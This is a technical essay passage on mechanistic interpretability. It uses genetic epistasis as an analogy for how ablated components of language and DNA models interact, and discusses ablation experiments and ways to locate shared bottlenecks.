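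### The comparison with genetics

Geneticists call non-additivity among mutations epistasis. Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits*. In global epistasis, an organism's fitness is a curved function of one trait to which the mutations contribute additively. In network epistasis, no single transformation makes the effects additive. Measuring global epistasis requires roughly one number per mutation plus a few for the curve, whereas measuring network epistasis requires at least one per interacting pair.

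The "bottleneck" in the title of Schulte and colleagues' paper is a narrow route of viable mutations between two forms of a protein, not the kind of shared bottleneck discussed here. Other researchers had found such a route between a red and a blue fluorescent protein by testing all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations, and had attributed it to epistatic constraints. Schulte and colleagues show that a model with only an additive trait and a curve produces these routes with high probability, so even a striking pattern may not require specific interactions.

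In *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems*, Russo, Husain and Murugan (2024) derive the same rank-one formula for biological systems in which most disturbances die away quickly and one, the soft mode, fades slowly. Mutations then affect fitness mainly by moving the system along that mode, and the pair term for two mutations is proportional to the product of their single effects. With two soft modes, the matrix of pair terms has rank two. Similarly, in ecology, if species affect each other only by competing for K resources, their interaction matrix has rank K, provided there are more species than resources. By analogy, the rank of a matrix of head interactions might suggest how many later variables the heads share.

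The analogy has limits. A soft mode depends on a system settling back towards equilibrium, which does not happen in a single pass through a transformer. Russo and colleagues also point out that some models with many random interactions produce the statistical patterns biologists call global epistasis, even though these models have no common variable. Finally, components in later layers take the outputs of earlier components as input, whereas mutations in a gene do not act on each other's outputs.

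*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* describes a further problem, which affects both fields: a global curve can always capture specific interactions, and specific interactions can always represent a global curve. The first claim holds because the curve can take any shape. If three heads contribute 1, 2 and 4, each of the eight coalitions has a different sum, so a sufficiently jagged function of the sum can reproduce any table of values. Saying that one curve explains the data is therefore informative only if the curve is simple, for example if it always rises or has two or three parameters.

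### Two rows of DNABERT-2

Two components that barely matter alone can matter a great deal together. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found this in DNABERT-2, a model that fills in masked stretches of a DNA sequence. Their components were rows of the matrix through which a feed-forward layer writes to the residual stream. Each row writes to one coordinate, and they chose rows with unusually large outputs.

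Zeroing row 264 of layer 9 raised the model's loss by 0.0218, and zeroing row 294 of the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Zeroing both raised it by 2.0400, of which 2.0118 was interaction. The damage is super-additive, so the rows are substitutes.

When the experimenters halved the rows instead of ablating them fully, the interaction was 0.0528. If the rows' outputs multiplied, or acted through a gentle curve, halving them would leave a quarter of the interaction, or about 0.50, which is roughly ten times the measured value. The response must therefore bend sharply somewhere between half suppression and full ablation. This could happen if either row alone can keep some quantity in its working range, but losing both moves it outside.

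That quantity may be unrelated to DNA. One possibility, which the study did not test, is normalization. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream have values of 100 and everything else has a combined length of 5. Removing one large value shortens the stream from 141 to 100, so normalization enlarges everything else by a factor of 1.4. Removing both shortens it to 5 and raises the factor to 28, while halving both gives a factor of only 2. Fixing the normalization factors at their values in the intact model during the ablations would show whether this explains the result.

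Ablating either row raises the loss whether or not the other is working, because the rows' average effects, 1.028 and 1.012, both exceed half the interaction (2.0118 / 2 = 1.006). The interaction is therefore not a crossover, despite its size, and for this pair alone some increasing transformation of the loss would make the effects additive.

Tzanakakis and colleagues also tested whether interactions help predict the effects of new ablations. They measured 118 combinations of ten rows, used 98 to fit and tune four models, and predicted the other 20. The table gives the median share of variance each model explained in the held-out combinations, across 100 ways of dividing the data. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average for every combination.

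| Model | Half suppression | Full ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: the sum of the measured single effects | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| Globally rescaled: that sum times one fitted number | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Flexible additive: a fitted contribution for each row | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise: fitted contributions plus 45 pair terms | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The pairwise model had smaller errors than the flexible additive model in all 100 divisions at both strengths, so the result did not depend on a lucky choice of held-out cases. The divisions are not independent confirmations, though, because they all reuse the same 118 measurements.

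The comparison lacks a curved additive model, which would pass the sum of the fitted contributions through one simple curve. The globally rescaled model doesn't do this, because multiplying a sum by a constant leaves it additive. A curved model would need about a dozen parameters instead of the pairwise model's 55, and if it predicted as well, most of the 45 pair terms would be effects of that one curve. Geneticists can make this comparison with *MoCHI*, which fits a global curve and specific pair terms together, for example to data on combinations of 12 mutations that affect how cells process one piece of a human gene.

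The published results already make a gentle common curve unlikely. With such a curve, the rows with the largest single effects would also have the largest pair terms. Rows 264 and 294 have very small single effects, yet their pair term was the largest of the 45 fitted at both strengths. Ablating row 603 of layer 5, another of the ten, lowered the loss by 13.2% on its own, which is almost certainly a much larger effect than theirs. A sharp bend in a variable that rows 264 and 294 mainly control would fit the results better.

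The same study found a true crossover among three rows of one layer in the language model SmolLM2-1.7B. The figures are percentage increases in loss.

| Ablated rows | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Excess damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

Ablating row 749 raises the loss by 2.2% when row 161 is working. When row 161 is already ablated, ablating row 749 lowers the loss from 287.2% above normal to 2.1% above. No increasing transformation of the loss can make those effects equal. All three single damages are positive but the excesses have different signs, so the matrix also fails the quick test for a gentle common curve. A result like this could easily be a programming error, so the experimenters repeated all the measurements with separately written code and got identical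 values.

Even here, the two rows could act on a shared variable. If row 749 raises some later quantity, row 161 lowers it, and only high values do harm, then ablating row 161 alone is disastrous but ablating both is safe. Tzanakakis and colleagues propose no mechanism. They note that the two rows have similar weights, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the rows produce opposite outputs that cancel. However, later layers could still use the two coordinates in opposite ways.

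### How to locate a bottleneck

An experimenter can start testing whether a variable is the bottleneck by recording it in the four runs that make up a mixed difference. For the capped unit, the input is 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is additive, and the output is 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is not, so the interaction arises in the unit. The cause would lie earlier if the input were already non-additive, perhaps because one head reads the other's output, and later or on a path that avoids the unit if the output were still additive.

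The next step is to hold the variable at its intact value while ablating the components. If the damage disappears, the components' effects pass through that variable. This test doesn't show where the nonlinearity is. If a unit outputs half the sum of its inputs and a later floor causes the interaction, holding the unit fixed also removes the interaction. We therefore need both measurements.

Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads of the Mary-and-John circuit at their intact outputs while ablating the name-movers. This increased the damage by 0.57, from 0.28 to 0.85. The damage from ablating the backups remains 0.30 and the joint damage remains 1.30, so the excess between the two groups falls from 0.72 to 0.15. Most of the interaction therefore comes from the backups changing their outputs when the name-movers are ablated. Holding eight random heads instead increased the damage by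 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a few random sets would make a poor control.

An experimenter can also restore the variable after the ablation, or insert its ablated value into an otherwise intact network. Tzanakakis and colleagues did all of this for one row of GENERator, a model that generates DNA, to see whether the row's effect depended on the first position in the sequence.

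| Intervention on the row | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.385 |
| Ablated at every position | 8.754 |
| Ablated only at the first position | 8.722 |
| Ablated everywhere except the first position | 6.386 |
| Ablated everywhere, then restored at the first position | 6.386 |
| Ablated everywhere, then restored at another position | 8.754 |

Almost all the damage passes through the first position. The fourth and fifth rows agree exactly because holding a value and restoring it lead to the same computation in a single pass, so their agreement mainly checks the code. The last row is more informative. Restoring enough of any network's later state will repair it, so a claim about a bottleneck requires showing that restoring a small variable repairs the network and that restoring another variable of the same size does not. This experiment covered one component. Studying an interaction would require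 the same interventions for both single ablations and for the joint one.

The experimenter should then repeat the analysis on another scale. If an interaction measured in accuracy disappears when measured in logit difference, a floor or threshold explains it better than a unit inside the network. If it remains in the logit difference but disappears when the normalization factors are fixed, normalization is the likely cause.

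### Separate heuristics or one mechanism

Interactions alone don't show whether a network does a task with one unified mechanism or with a collection of separate heuristics, meaning simple rules that each supply some of the evidence or handle some of the cases. Either can produce additive effects or strong interactions, even though additive effects might seem to suggest heuristics, and strong interactions a mechanism whose parts depend on each other.

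| | Small interactions | Large interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heuristics | Each adds its own evidence to the logits | Either one is enough to settle the answer |
| One mechanism | A unit averages the signals it receives | Each step needs the one before |

There is good evidence for the lower-left cell. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each model carries out one explicit algorithm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such models by replacing one component's output with its output on another input. In 99 of them, the interaction between the component and the rest of the network was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each of the program's variables in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects simply add. Trained networks rarely keep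 variables this separate, but the example shows that small interactions do not imply heuristics.

A yes-or-no outcome can make additive contributions look redundant, and it can also make two kinds of experiment disagree. Khemais proves that inserting any one component's output from a second input can flip the decision even when ablating any one component does not. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 on the current input and +3 on the second, and the answer is yes when the sum is positive. Inserting one output from the second input changes the sum from −1 to 2.5 and flips the answer. Ablating one component changes the sum to −0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged. Each component therefore looks important when its output is replaced but not when it is ablated, even though there is no interaction or self-repair.

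The signs of the interactions may be more useful than their size. In yeast, when genes are grouped by related function, the interactions between any two groups tend to have the same sign. Halu and Bianconi (2012), in *Monochromaticity in Neutral Evolutionary Network Models*, model one explanation, in which the damage from losing two genes is sub-additive if they serve the same protein complex and super-additive if they serve different complexes that can do the same job. If heuristics behaved like those interchangeable complexes, heads within one heuristic would be complements and heads in different heuristics would be substitutes.

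In a neural network trained on single-cell data, all 20 tested pairs of features from the same biological pathway had sub-additive effects, with a median ratio of joint effect to summed individual effects of 0.74. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) interprets this as redundancy, but features that depend on each other would produce it too. Without pairs from different pathways for comparison, the result can't show whether the sign of an interaction indicates that two features share a pathway.

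The three-head network shows why even ablating every combination of heads may not settle whether they form one mechanism or two separate ones. Its value table fits both a single mechanism, in which C supplies information that either A or B can deliver, and two overlapping routes, C with A and C with B. The two descriptions predict the same result for every ablation, so choosing between them requires a definition of "separate" that refers to something other than ablation results, such as what information each head carries.

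A better test uses prompts on which the two supposed heuristics give different answers. If ablating one group of heads removes the first heuristic's answers, and ablating another group removes the second's, the network can use each heuristic without the other. That would be good evidence that the heuristics are separate, even if their effects on ordinary prompts were strongly non-additive.
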